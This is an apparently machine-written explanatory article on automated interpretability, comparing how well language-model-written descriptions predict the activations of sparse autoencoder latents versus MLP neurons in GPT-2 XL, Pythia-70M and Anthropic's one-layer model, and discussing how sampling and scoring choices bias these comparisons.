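# Automated interpretability scores of sparse dictionary latents and neurons compared

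## Neurons, dictionary latents and automated explanations

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what makes part of another neural network respond, and scores how well the description predicts that part's behaviour on new text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to write the descriptions. OpenAI published descriptions and scores for every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2, and called the descriptions imperfect.

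Within months, other researchers applied the procedure to the latents of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few components from a long list. Several groups reported that latents score higher than neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, attribute the field's move from neurons to learned lists of components largely to these scores.

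### Neurons and residual-stream dimensions

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and starts with a vector of numbers for each one. Each layer in turn adds its output to that vector. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and each of its coordinates is a residual-stream dimension.

Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. In the standard form described in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the MLP multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce the vector it adds to the residual stream. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the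 rest unchanged. A neuron is one coordinate of the MLP's hidden vector after the nonlinearity. The one-layer model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic examined in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) had 128 residual-stream dimensions and 512 neurons.

Newer model families such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen slightly complicate the definition of a neuron. Their MLPs are gated, so each hidden coordinate is the product of two quantities computed from the input and can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Shabalin and Piotrowski count every such neuron as two units, one for each sign, because the input directions that make it positive and negative are nearly perpendicular. If a study combines the signs, a single description has to cover two largely unrelated triggers.

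In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a basis privileged when something in the architecture makes its coordinate directions special. A ReLU makes the neuron basis privileged because it acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating the hidden vector before the ReLU changes what the MLP computes. Residual-stream dimensions are not privileged in this way. This gives us a reason to hope that single neurons are meaningful, but does not guarantee that they are.

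Nothing similar is true of the residual stream, at least to a first approximation. Layers read from it and write to it through matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream, build the compensating rotation into every matrix that touches it, and get a model with the same outputs but entirely different coordinates.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, set out this argument and showed that trained models don't behave as it predicts. They measured kurtosis, a statistic for the heaviness of a distribution's tails, which should equal 3 if the model's features point in random directions. The activations had far heavier tails, and randomly rotating them brought the kurtosis to almost exactly 3. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding error as causes, and suspected the Adam optimizer, which rescales the training update for each parameter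 separately.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched coordinates of Pythia-160M to their best single counterparts in other models. The matched pairs correlated at 0.27 on average, against 0.25 after a random rotation, and the native coordinates correlated better in all 12 pairs of models. This advantage is consistent but small, so a residual-stream dimension is a weak baseline for a latent. Outscoring one is only slightly stronger evidence than outscoring a random direction, whereas the architecture gives a reason to expect a neuron to be meaningful.

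### Polysemanticity and superposition

That claim often fails in practice. One neuron in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. This neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it fires in several unrelated contexts. An explainer shown mostly citations will produce a description that fails on the Korean text, while a description that covers every context hardly describes a single concept.

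The leading proposed cause is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in Korean") than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the rest. Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced the effect in toy networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but stored extra ones in directions that were not perpendicular when the features were rarely active. Features stored this way interfere with each other, since one active feature looks like several others being slightly active, but rare features are seldom active together, so there is little interference. A single neuron then contributes to many feature directions.

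Neurons can become polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small example. A network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and its text contains four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only on feature A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though the network has no superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that training language models to have sparse neurons would not make the neurons monosemantic, and turned to decomposing the activations of a trained model.

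### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce a model's activation vectors while keeping few of its hidden units active at once. For an activation vector x, the version that Bricken and colleagues used computes

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

and its training minimises, on average over the data,

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

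The encoder, with its matrix W_e and bias b_e, turns x into a list f of non-negative activations, most of them zero. Each entry of f is a latent, and each column of W_d is the direction for one latent. The decoder rebuilds x as the bias b_d plus the sum of these directions, weighted by the activations in f. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activation, and the constant λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The columns of W_d must have length one because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the directions to compensate.

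Sparse autoencoders vary in design. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used the transpose of the encoder matrix as the decoder matrix. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the sparsity penalty and kept only the k largest latents for each token, a rule known as TopK.

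In the one-layer model, the method recovered a latent that fires mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The latent's direction has sizeable components on 27 neurons. The neuron whose activity tracks it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone inspecting the model neuron by neuron would never have found an Arabic unit. Bricken and colleagues picked this latent because it was easy to analyse, so it is weak evidence about the typical latent.

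A dictionary is the full set of latents and their directions, and its width is the number of latents. Widths in the one-layer study ranged from 512, the number of neurons, to 131,072. Latents can become more specific as width increases. As the dictionary grew from 512 latents to 4,096 and then 16,384, the number of latents for base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) rose from one to three to many more, each narrower than the original.

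The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Under TopK, the designer sets it directly. Latents that never fire are called dead, and Gao and colleagues follow the convention of counting a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died, but only 7% were dead in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4. The share of dead latents also depends partly on the text used to measure it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of web text, and 15% of the latents never fired. On text closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% never fired.

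Some comparisons use transcoders, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) define in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder has a sparse hidden layer like an SAE's, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input.

Papers in this literature use terms inconsistently enough to cause mistakes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues consider three working definitions of "feature" without choosing one. Paulo and colleagues call the hidden units of an SAE both "features" and "neurons", while de Varda and colleagues use "neurons" for residual-stream coordinates. From here on, "neuron" means only a coordinate of an MLP's hidden vector after the nonlinearity, "latent" means a hidden unit of an SAE or transcoder, and "unit" means any neuron, latent or other direction that a description is about.

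### From activating text to a score

Nearly all the studies follow the same three steps, and the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues is a typical case.

1. Run the model over a large body of text and record where each unit fires and how strongly. They used 10 million tokens, in passages of 256.
2. Show some of the activating passages to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description of what they have in common. Their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, saw 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed.
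3. Give the description, without the unit's true activations, to a language model acting as scorer, and have it predict the unit's behaviour on other passages. The prediction may be an activation for every token, or a yes or no for a whole passage or for a set of highlighted tokens. The score measures agreement with what the unit really did.

An automated interpretability score depends on the explainer, the scorer and the chosen text as well as on the neuron or latent being described, though people tend to read it as a measure of the unit alone. A low score may mean that the unit is polysemantic, that the explainer missed a simple pattern, or that the scorer could not apply a good description. Paulo and colleagues found that larger explainers raise scores and smaller scorers lower them, and that descriptions written only from a unit's strongest activations do worse, on average, than those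 written from a sample of its whole range. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in such scores to choices in the pipeline.

The layout of the test passages can matter as much as their content. In a public set of scoring data for GPT-2 small, the activating passages are 17-token windows with the strongest activation on the ninth token. The scorer has to judge whether the marked tokens fit the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) tested a rule that ignores the description and checks only whether the ninth token is marked. Its accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of passage, was 0.979, against 0.838 for the language-model scorers. The scorers do not seem to have relied on this pattern much, because they rarely agreed with the rule on the few items it got wrong. Still, a high score on data like these need not come from a good description.

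### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

If the score depends on the whole setup, a difference between latents and neurons is informative only when the rest of the setup stays the same.

The units being compared should come from the same site in the model. The cleanest design is to train an SAE on the MLP's hidden vector and compare its latents with that vector's coordinates, as Bricken and colleagues did. Comparing residual-stream latents with MLP neurons mixes the effects of dictionary and site, and Paulo and colleagues found slightly higher scores for SAEs on the residual stream than on MLP outputs. Cunningham and colleagues stayed at one site when they compared latents with residual-stream dimensions, but those dimensions are a weak baseline. They also set each dimension's negative activations to zero, so the explainer received only part of the dimension's activity.

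Passages for latents and neurons should also be drawn from the same text by the same rule, though this does not make the test equally hard for both. On the random passages in the one-layer study, 88% of a latent's activations were zero on average, compared with 54% of a neuron's. Random passages therefore mostly test whether the scorer can predict zeros for a latent, but often require it to predict how strongly a neuron activates. Passages from the top of the activation range can instead make neurons seem more interpretable than they are, because many polysemantic neurons appear to respond to a single concept there and respond to others only at weaker activations.

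Latents and neurons must be explained and scored by the same models, with the same prompts. Bricken and colleagues used Claude as both explainer and scorer, and the worked examples they gave it described latents, so the prompts may have suited latents better than neurons. *DECODE* (2026) raises the possibility that a model used in both roles will favour its own descriptions, and argues that scoring by classification reduces this risk.

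Finally, the study needs a rule for which units enter the sample. The model fixes the number of neurons, but a dictionary's designer chooses the number of latents, and some of those are dead or fire too rarely to supply enough passages. The study must drop these latents, which removes a kind of unit that is common only in dictionaries. It must also decide how to weight the latents that remain. In the late layers of a Gemma model with one billion parameters, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that 5.9% of a transcoder's latents closely match a single neuron, yet these account for 57.9% of all latent activations. A sample that draws every latent with equal probability will contain few of them, while one that draws latents in proportion to how often they fire will consist largely of units that are already close to being neurons.

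## Predicting activations token by token: the comparisons on GPT-2 XL and Pythia

The simulation score is a demanding test of a description because the scorer must predict an activation for every token. Bills and colleagues introduced it in May 2023 to grade descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons. They used GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer.

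### How the score works

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure. OpenAI's researchers ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 passages and, for each neuron, kept the 20 passages that activated it most. They took the explainer's examples from these because strongly activating examples led to better descriptions than random ones. They gave the explainer each token with its activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, and it wrote a short description. The scorer then predicted a number from 0 to 10 for each token in further passages.

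The scorer gives a probability to each number on the scale, and the prediction is the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities, so it can be a fraction. This only works with a model whose provider reveals its output probabilities, and other researchers later had to use a weaker scorer for that reason.

If a_t is the unit's true activation at token t and s_t is the predicted one, the score is the Pearson correlation between them:

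ρ = Σ (a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √( Σ (a_t − ā)² · Σ (s_t − s̄)² )

The sums run over all the scored tokens, and ā and s̄ are averages over the same tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true activations, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relation to them. The score doesn't depend on overall scale, so predictions that are half as large as they should be at every token still score 1, and rescaling the activations affects the score only through rounding. The square of a positive score is the share of the variation in the unit's activations that the predictions account for after the best linear rescaling. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variation, and a score of 0.15 to about 2%.

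*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports an average score of 0.15 for GPT-2 XL's neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total, had descriptions that captured more than half of the variation, which corresponds to a score above about 0.71.

These low scores are only partly due to a weak explainer. Bills and colleagues found that people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, but the human descriptions scored low too. The scorer also did worse than human scorers, so it probably underrated some good descriptions. Scores were lower in deeper layers and dropped sharply in larger models. The average of 0.15 in GPT-2 XL is therefore not a useful baseline for latents in a model twenty times smaller, and only comparisons within one model are very informative.

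A description could score well because GPT-4 can use it even though people cannot. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues checked for this and found that people also preferred the higher-scoring descriptions.

### Top-and-random sampling

The score also depends on which tokens go into the correlation. Many units rarely fire on random text. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a unit that fires on about 0.01% of tokens, whenever the text mentions Socrates or Los Angeles. If the firings are independent of one another, five random passages of 64 tokens have about a 3% chance of containing at least one. If the unit never fires in those passages, its true activation doesn't vary and the correlation is undefined.

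Bills and colleagues therefore emphasised scores on a mixture of passages. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes the mixture as five passages with top activations and five random ones. Each score is a single correlation over all ten passages. The top passages ensure there is some activation to predict, and the random ones test whether the description wrongly predicts activation on ordinary text.

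Top-and-random sampling is lenient, partly on purpose. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple description, and Atkinson and Feucht explain that this sampling lets researchers judge the method as if that problem were already solved. In Zhang and Wang's example, the strongest passages might all mention Socrates. The explanation would then leave out the neuron's other trigger, Los Angeles, and a handful of random passages would almost never expose the omission. If a neuron fires often, its other triggers are more likely to appear in the random passages. The sampling can therefore inflate the scores of units that fire rarely, and latents tend to fire less often than neurons.

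It can also give a high score to a description that is too broad. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" and a description that mentions both 2000 and 2001. Half of what the description covers is wrong, but it can still earn a perfect score unless "2001" appears in the test passages. If 1% of passages in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that at least one of five random passages does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

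To see how much this matters in practice, they randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit each description, put these into sentences, and searched a corpus for other text that activated the neuron. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons.

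These descriptions are therefore informative, but much less accurate than a correlation above 0.8 suggests. Part of the shortfall comes from the stricter standard used by Huang and colleagues, who counted any activation above zero as firing. OpenAI claimed only that a description scoring 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Huang and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.1 between the simulation score and F1, but all 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range can hide a relationship that holds across neurons in general.

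Huang and colleagues did not test latents, but their argument still applies to latents, perhaps more strongly, because an explainer can more easily describe a narrow unit too broadly. The random passages will seldom contain the near misses that would reveal the mistake.

### Directions optimised for a high score

Even if individual neurons are hard to describe, weighted combinations of neurons in the same layer might be easier. Bills and colleagues treated a layer's hidden activations as vectors and searched for combinations, or directions, whose activity GPT-4 could describe well. They credit the idea and the experiments to Leo Gao.

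The search starts from a random direction v. Its activation at token t is v·h_t, where h_t is the vector of neuron activations. GPT-4 describes the direction and predicts its activations from the description, just as it would for a neuron. The procedure then holds those predictions fixed and adjusts v to raise the correlation:

ρ(v) = Cov(v·h, s) / ( √(vᵀΣv) · σ_s )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the neuron activations and σ_s is the standard deviation of the predictions. Holding s fixed makes the expression differentiable, so gradient ascent can be used to maximize it. If Σ is invertible, the maximum is at v ∝ Σ⁻¹ Cov(h, s), the direction that an ordinary linear regression would use to predict s from the neurons. This adjusts the direction to fit its description better. GPT-4 then writes a new description for the adjusted direction, and the cycle repeats.

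Atkinson and Feucht report that the optimised directions in layer 10 had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. About 98.5% of the neurons scored below the directions' average.

The comparison favors the directions, because the procedure selected them by the same score it reported but did not select the neurons that way. Still, such a large difference shows that GPT-4 could describe and predict some directions in layer 10, so the low neuron scores are not due only to the limits of the explainer and scorer.

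These directions may not be a useful replacement for neurons. The objective doesn't require them to account for the layer's activity, and a search could return many versions of the same easily explained direction. Training a sparse autoencoder does require the latents to reconstruct the activations together, and it never uses descriptions or scores. High scores would therefore be more surprising for latents than for directions chosen to score highly.

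### A first test on Pythia-70M

In a small pilot study in July 2023, researchers tested this on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model from the research group EleutherAI. They trained a dictionary of 2,048 latents on the MLP in layer 1 (counting from zero), which has 2,048 neurons. It was the only MLP dictionary they had tested by then.

They took one 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Using only one per line kept the top fragments varied, since several from the same document could create spurious correlations. For each unit, they found the 20 fragments with the highest average activation and showed GPT-4 five of them. GPT-3.5 then predicted the activations on five other top fragments and five random ones. The cost limited them to 40 to 150 units per method.

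They compared the latents with neurons, random directions and two older ways of choosing directions:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) picks perpendicular directions in order, each capturing as much of the remaining variance as possible.
- Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose activations are as far as possible from a normal distribution, on the theory that a mixture of many independent signals looks roughly normal and a single signal does not.

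Latents had a higher average top-and-random score than any of these. PCA and ICA did no better than the neurons. The first 30 or so of the 2,048 principal components were often highly interpretable, but the later ones had no noticeable advantage over neurons. PCA's average therefore overstates how interpretable its components are overall, because the researchers scored the first units on each list. Principal components are ordered by variance, while the order of neurons and latents is arbitrary.

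One of the latents also shows how a mediocre description can lower the score of a simple unit. GPT-4 described it as firing on the dollar sign in financial text, and it scored 0.38. But in one fragment listing three prices, it fired at 5.5 on the pound sign, 3.7 on the euro sign and 4.9 on the dollar sign, and not at all on the other eleven tokens. Predicting activation on the dollar sign alone gives a correlation of 0.55 there, while predicting equal activation on all three currency signs gives 0.98, so broadening the description by a few words would have removed nearly all the error in that fragment.

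The comparison had a more serious possible flaw. A latent's activation is ReLU(w·x + b), and the learned bias b is almost always negative. The latent therefore stays at zero until the input lies far enough along its direction w. A random direction has no such threshold, so weak interference from other features can give it a small positive activation on many unrelated tokens. Latents might have scored higher because of the threshold rather than because training had found better directions. (Neurons have already passed through a bias and a nonlinearity of their own, but the model did not learn those to make them sparse in the same way.)

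To separate the two effects, the researchers removed the bias from the latents, which still scored well above neurons and random directions under top-and-random sampling. They also gave the baselines a proportionate negative bias followed by a ReLU, but this brought no noticeable improvement. The directions themselves therefore seem to explain most of the latents' advantage on this measure.

The threshold mattered much more on random fragments alone. Without their bias, latents were almost useless for predicting variation in these fragments, while adding a bias to neurons and random directions raised their scores slightly at most. To describe a latent's activity in ordinary text, one therefore has to treat the direction and its threshold as a single unit.

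The researchers suspected that a bias has two opposing effects on the mixed score. It removes noise, which makes the activations within a fragment easier to predict. However, they had chosen their random fragments from those in which the unit was active at least once. For a sparse unit with a high threshold, such fragments resemble the top ones more closely, so the scorer has more trouble telling the two groups apart than it does for a unit that is active almost everywhere.

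### How pooling produced a tie in the residual stream

The same pilot also included a dictionary trained on the residual stream at layer 2. Its latents had no higher top-and-random scores than the residual-stream dimensions. The dimensions scored higher than the neurons had in the MLP, and well above random directions. This was odd, since there is no architectural reason to expect these coordinates to be meaningful.

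Latents beat every baseline on both the top fragments and the random fragments when the researchers scored the two kinds separately. The tie appeared only when the researchers computed a single correlation over both kinds.

This can happen, for example, when a unit has high activations throughout one fragment and low ones throughout another, and the scorer predicts this difference but gets every variation between neighbouring tokens backwards.

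| | Top fragment | Random fragment |
|---|---:|---:|
| True activations | 8, 9, 8, 9 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Predicted activations | 9, 8, 9, 8 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Correlation within the fragment | −1 | −1 |

The correlation over all eight tokens is 0.97, even though the predictions within each fragment are completely wrong, because the difference between the fragments is so large. For fragments of equal length, the total covariance is the average covariance within fragments plus the covariance between the fragments' means. In this example, it is −0.25 + 16 = 15.75. The true and predicted activations each have a variance of 16.25, so the correlation is 15.75 / 16.25 ≈ 0.97.

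Similarly, several residual-stream dimensions stayed high throughout passages consisting largely of numbers. A description such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists" let the scorer separate these passages from random text, but barely helped it predict which tokens within them had the highest activations. Choosing top fragments by average activation probably made this worse, since it favours fragments in which a unit stays high throughout.

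Pooling raises the score much less for a latent that fires on isolated tokens. If the scorer predicted one constant value for every token in the top fragments and zero for every token in the random ones, its predictions would have a correlation of 0.99 with the true activations of the unit in the table. Now consider a latent that fires on one token in each of five top fragments, always at the same strength, and never in five random fragments, where every fragment has 64 tokens. The same predictions would have a correlation of only 0.09 with its activations, so the scorer has to find the right token to do well.

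The size of the effect therefore varies with how densely a unit fires. Top-and-random sampling biases comparisons between sparse latents and dense residual-stream dimensions in favor of the dimensions.

Whether this counts as an error depends partly on the description's purpose. A description of a dimension as high in numerical text is true and possibly useful, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know what the model computes at each token. A single correlation cannot distinguish knowledge of the kind of text from knowledge of the computation at each token.

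Latents that appeared in almost identical form in separate training runs did better than the rest, even on the mixed score. They included latents for the article "a" and for the word "as" in comparisons. The researchers thought the difference might mean that their training was not yet good enough, but noted that dictionaries may simply be most likely to share common features with simple meanings.

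### Latents across six layers

Cunningham and colleagues presented the full study at ICLR in 2024, extending the test to the residual stream in all six layers of Pythia-70M. They trained dictionaries with 1,024 latents, twice the number of residual-stream dimensions, and scored 150 units for each method. Scoring was almost the same as in the pilot. GPT-3.5 again made the predictions because OpenAI's public interface did not provide GPT-4's output probabilities.

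In this small model, latents now scored far above all the baselines in the early layers, even under top-and-random sampling. The lead shrank with depth. By layer 4 the latents scored about the same as ICA, the best baseline, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage.

Cunningham and colleagues also list the first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary:

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Top-and-random score |
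|---|---:|
| Parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words starting with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

Their average is 0.31, far from perfect, and the second description is worse than none. Five latents are too few to estimate the average for the dictionary, but they give a rough idea of the spread, with a standard deviation of about 0.28. If that is typical, the 95% margin of error is about 0.04 or 0.05 for an average of 150 units and about 0.09 for an average of 40. Samples of these sizes can establish the large lead in the early layers but cannot reliably rank methods with similar scores, as in the last layers.

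Cunningham and colleagues suggest several reasons for the decline. Sparse autoencoders may work less well in later layers. Or later features may be more complex because they build on earlier ones, or may be better explained by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. The language models used for scoring also perform poorly on patterns that involve the previous or next token instead of the current one.

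Cunningham and colleagues describe a last-layer latent that promotes closing parentheses as the next token. The earlier latents that activate it respond to various things that can precede a closing parenthesis, such as dates, acronyms and phrases. The latent's role is easy to state from its output, but an explainer that sees only the activating text has to work out that these different tokens all come just before a parenthesis might close. Because they chose this latent as a case study, it shows that a clear latent can exist in the last layer, but not that such latents are common there.

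The GPT-2 XL results lend some support to explanations based on the scoring, because neurons there also had lower scores in deeper layers and no autoencoder was involved. Pythia's later layers may still have worse dictionaries, and both causes could easily operate together.

#### Random fragments and thresholds

Because top-and-random sampling can mislead, Cunningham and colleagues repeated the scoring with random fragments only. Every method scored much lower, but the latents still consistently beat the baselines, most clearly in the early layers. This agrees with the pilot's separate scores and makes it hard to attribute the latents' advantage to pooling, which tends to help the dense baselines anyway.

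They argue that this test probably understates the latents' lead. Latents fire on fewer tokens than the other units, so a small random sample contains less of the activity their descriptions should explain. Even the mixed test covered only 640 tokens per unit, and a random sample of that size would miss the strongest activations of all but the most common latents. As in the pilot, each random fragment had to contain some variation in activation. This avoided undefined scores, but it means that the "random" fragments for a rare latent were not the same kind of sample as those for a unit that is nearly always active.

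They also re-examined whether thresholds explained the latents' lead. A PCA direction is active for every input on one side of a plane through the origin, whereas a latent's negative bias moves the plane so that far fewer inputs activate it. To make activity similarly sparse, they allowed only K directions from PCA or ICA to be active on each token, where K was the average number of active latents in a dictionary with as many latents as the layer had dimensions. This accounted for at most a small fraction of the latents' lead. Together with the pilot's experiments on the bias, this result makes it unlikely that silencing most of an arbitrary set of directions would match the latents. The test covered PCA and ICA, but not neurons that a model has learned to use sparsely.

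Dictionary size also had little effect on the scores. Latents scored higher than the baselines even in dictionaries with fewer latents than the layer had dimensions, so having more units than dimensions cannot explain why the latents were easier to describe in these experiments. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, so they captured more of the layer's activity with latents that were about equally easy to describe.

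Cunningham and colleagues also looked for simple statistics that predict a latent's score. The mean and variance of a latent's activations were almost unrelated to its score. Positive skew had a correlation of about 0.2 with the score, and kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, had a correlation of 0.24 according to their text and 0.15 according to their table. One would expect this if directions that mix many features have roughly normal activations and cleaner directions occasionally have very large ones. The same pattern may explain why ICA, which finds directions with non-normal activations, was the strongest baseline. But correlations this weak leave nearly all of the variation in scores unexplained.

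#### The residual-stream baseline

Cunningham and colleagues found residual-stream dimensions no more interpretable than random directions, whereas the pilot had found them much more interpretable at layer 2. Pooling can explain how dimensions that follow the topic of a passage scored highly in the pilot, but it does not explain why the advantage disappeared, because the full study also used top-and-random sampling. The choice of dimensions or small changes to the procedure may have been responsible. The pilot's large advantage is the more surprising result, because earlier evidence suggests that these dimensions align only slightly with meaningful features.

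The lead over PCA and ICA makes the residual-stream result more convincing than the lead over these dimensions does, because PCA and ICA choose their directions from the data.

The comparison also does not measure what the latents leave out. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 2 with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 25 to 40. The original coordinates lose nothing, because they are the activations. Part of the latents' advantage might therefore come from leaving out activity that is hard to describe, and an average score over latents does not penalize this.

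### Dead latents in the MLP layers

The residual-stream experiments provide little evidence about neurons. Cunningham and colleagues repeated the comparison in the MLP layers and describe the results as mixed. They found many latents that were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never fired.

In the middle and later layers, a dictionary with twice as many latents as the MLP had neurons (4,096 for an MLP with 2,048) might have fewer than half of its latents active enough to score, leaving fewer usable latents than neurons. In the early layers, a large fraction of the latents were active. Some latents died even without a penalty on their activity. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the MLP's nonlinearity, which leaves much of the space of possible activation vectors empty, so a latent can easily get stuck where inputs almost never activate it. Separate encoder and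 decoder matrices kept more latents alive than the tied matrices they used elsewhere, but did not solve the problem.

A dictionary's average score excludes dead latents and those that rarely fire, because the scoring procedure skipped every unit whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments. The fragments contain 3.2 million tokens in total, so the procedure would usually skip a latent that fires on one token in 200,000, though it would keep almost every neuron.

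Leaving out latents that never fire is reasonable if the question is how well we can describe the units that contribute to the reconstruction. Omitting latents that fire very rarely is harder to justify, since they do contribute sometimes. Leaving them out lowers the dictionary's average score if they respond to narrow and obvious things, such as an unusual name, but raises it if they fire on scattered tokens with nothing in common. We can't determine which is true from the scores of the remaining latents.

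## Scoring across the whole range of activation: Anthropic's comparisons

The Pythia studies scored units on their strongest fragments and on random ones, so a unit's moderate activations hardly affected the score. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues published a comparison across the whole range of activation, using the latents and neurons of their one-layer model. Anthropic repeated it the next year on a commercial model.

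They changed the sampling for two reasons. First, top examples make many polysemantic neurons look more interpretable than they are. Second, a latent is inactive on most random text, so the scorer can do well on a top-and-random test just by distinguishing large activations from zero. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the description fits text that activates the latent at, say, a third of its maximum.

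Latents, too, can score lower when the test covers the whole range of activation. Arabic script makes up 98% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent's activation exceeds 5, but only 25% of those on which it is barely active. A test built from its top examples would make the latent look like a nearly perfect detector of Arabic.

### Sixty excerpts of nine tokens

For each unit, the researchers divided the range between zero and its maximum activation into evenly spaced intervals and took excerpts from each. An excerpt consists of one selected token and the four tokens on either side. Claude 2 acted as both explainer and scorer, with separate excerpts for the two jobs:

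| Kind of excerpt | For the explainer | For the scorer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Top interval | 10 | 6 |
| Twelve lower intervals, two from each | 24 | 24 |
| Random text | 5 | 10 |
| Top activating tokens in other contexts | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 49 | 60 |

The excerpts in the fourth row work as near misses. If a latent fires on "the" in writing about machine learning, these excerpts contain "the" in other kinds of text, so a description that mentions only the word will lead the scorer to predict activation where there is none. Huang and colleagues had criticised top-and-random sampling because its random passages seldom contain such cases. Near misses matter a good deal for dictionaries. One of the larger dictionaries for the one-layer model, for example, has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.

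Some overly broad descriptions will still pass the test. One of the three base64 latents in the main dictionary responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The description "base64 strings" is too broad for this latent, but the test would reveal this only if some excerpts contained base64 that encodes something else.

The explainer also saw which interval each excerpt came from, and which next tokens the unit makes most and least likely. Bills and colleagues gave their explainer only text and activations. The extra information could help latents more than neurons if latents have more coherent effects on the output, so the score doesn't only measure how well activating text explains a unit.

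The scorer saw the 60 excerpts in random order, without these labels, and wrote a predicted activation from 0 to 9 after each token. That gives 540 predictions per unit. The researchers removed repeated excerpts and dropped the few units that then had fewer than 20 excerpts.

### Ranks instead of sizes

The score is the Spearman correlation between the true and predicted activations, which is the Pearson correlation between their ranks. It equals 1 whenever the predictions put the tokens in the right order, even if the predicted sizes are wrong.

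On a sparse unit, Spearman correlation mostly measures whether the scorer can tell active tokens from inactive ones. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0 on eight tokens and activations of 2 and 9 on two others. If the scorer picks out the two active tokens but swaps their strengths, the Pearson correlation is only 0.33. The Spearman correlation is 0.98, because the eight zeros share a rank below both active tokens and the swap exchanges two neighbouring ranks. If the unit were active on every token, the scorer would have to put all ten in order to do well.

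Bricken and colleagues also computed Pearson correlations and found almost identical distributions and the same overall conclusions, so the choice of correlation, which could have favoured latents, doesn't explain their result.

Neither correlation is defined when the scorer predicts the same value for every token, most often zero. Anthropic scored such units as zero, which produces a visible bump at zero in the plots. Dropping them would have hidden failures. If 20 of 100 units receive constant predictions and the other 80 average 0.5, the overall average is 0.4 when the 20 are scored as zero and 0.5 when they are dropped.

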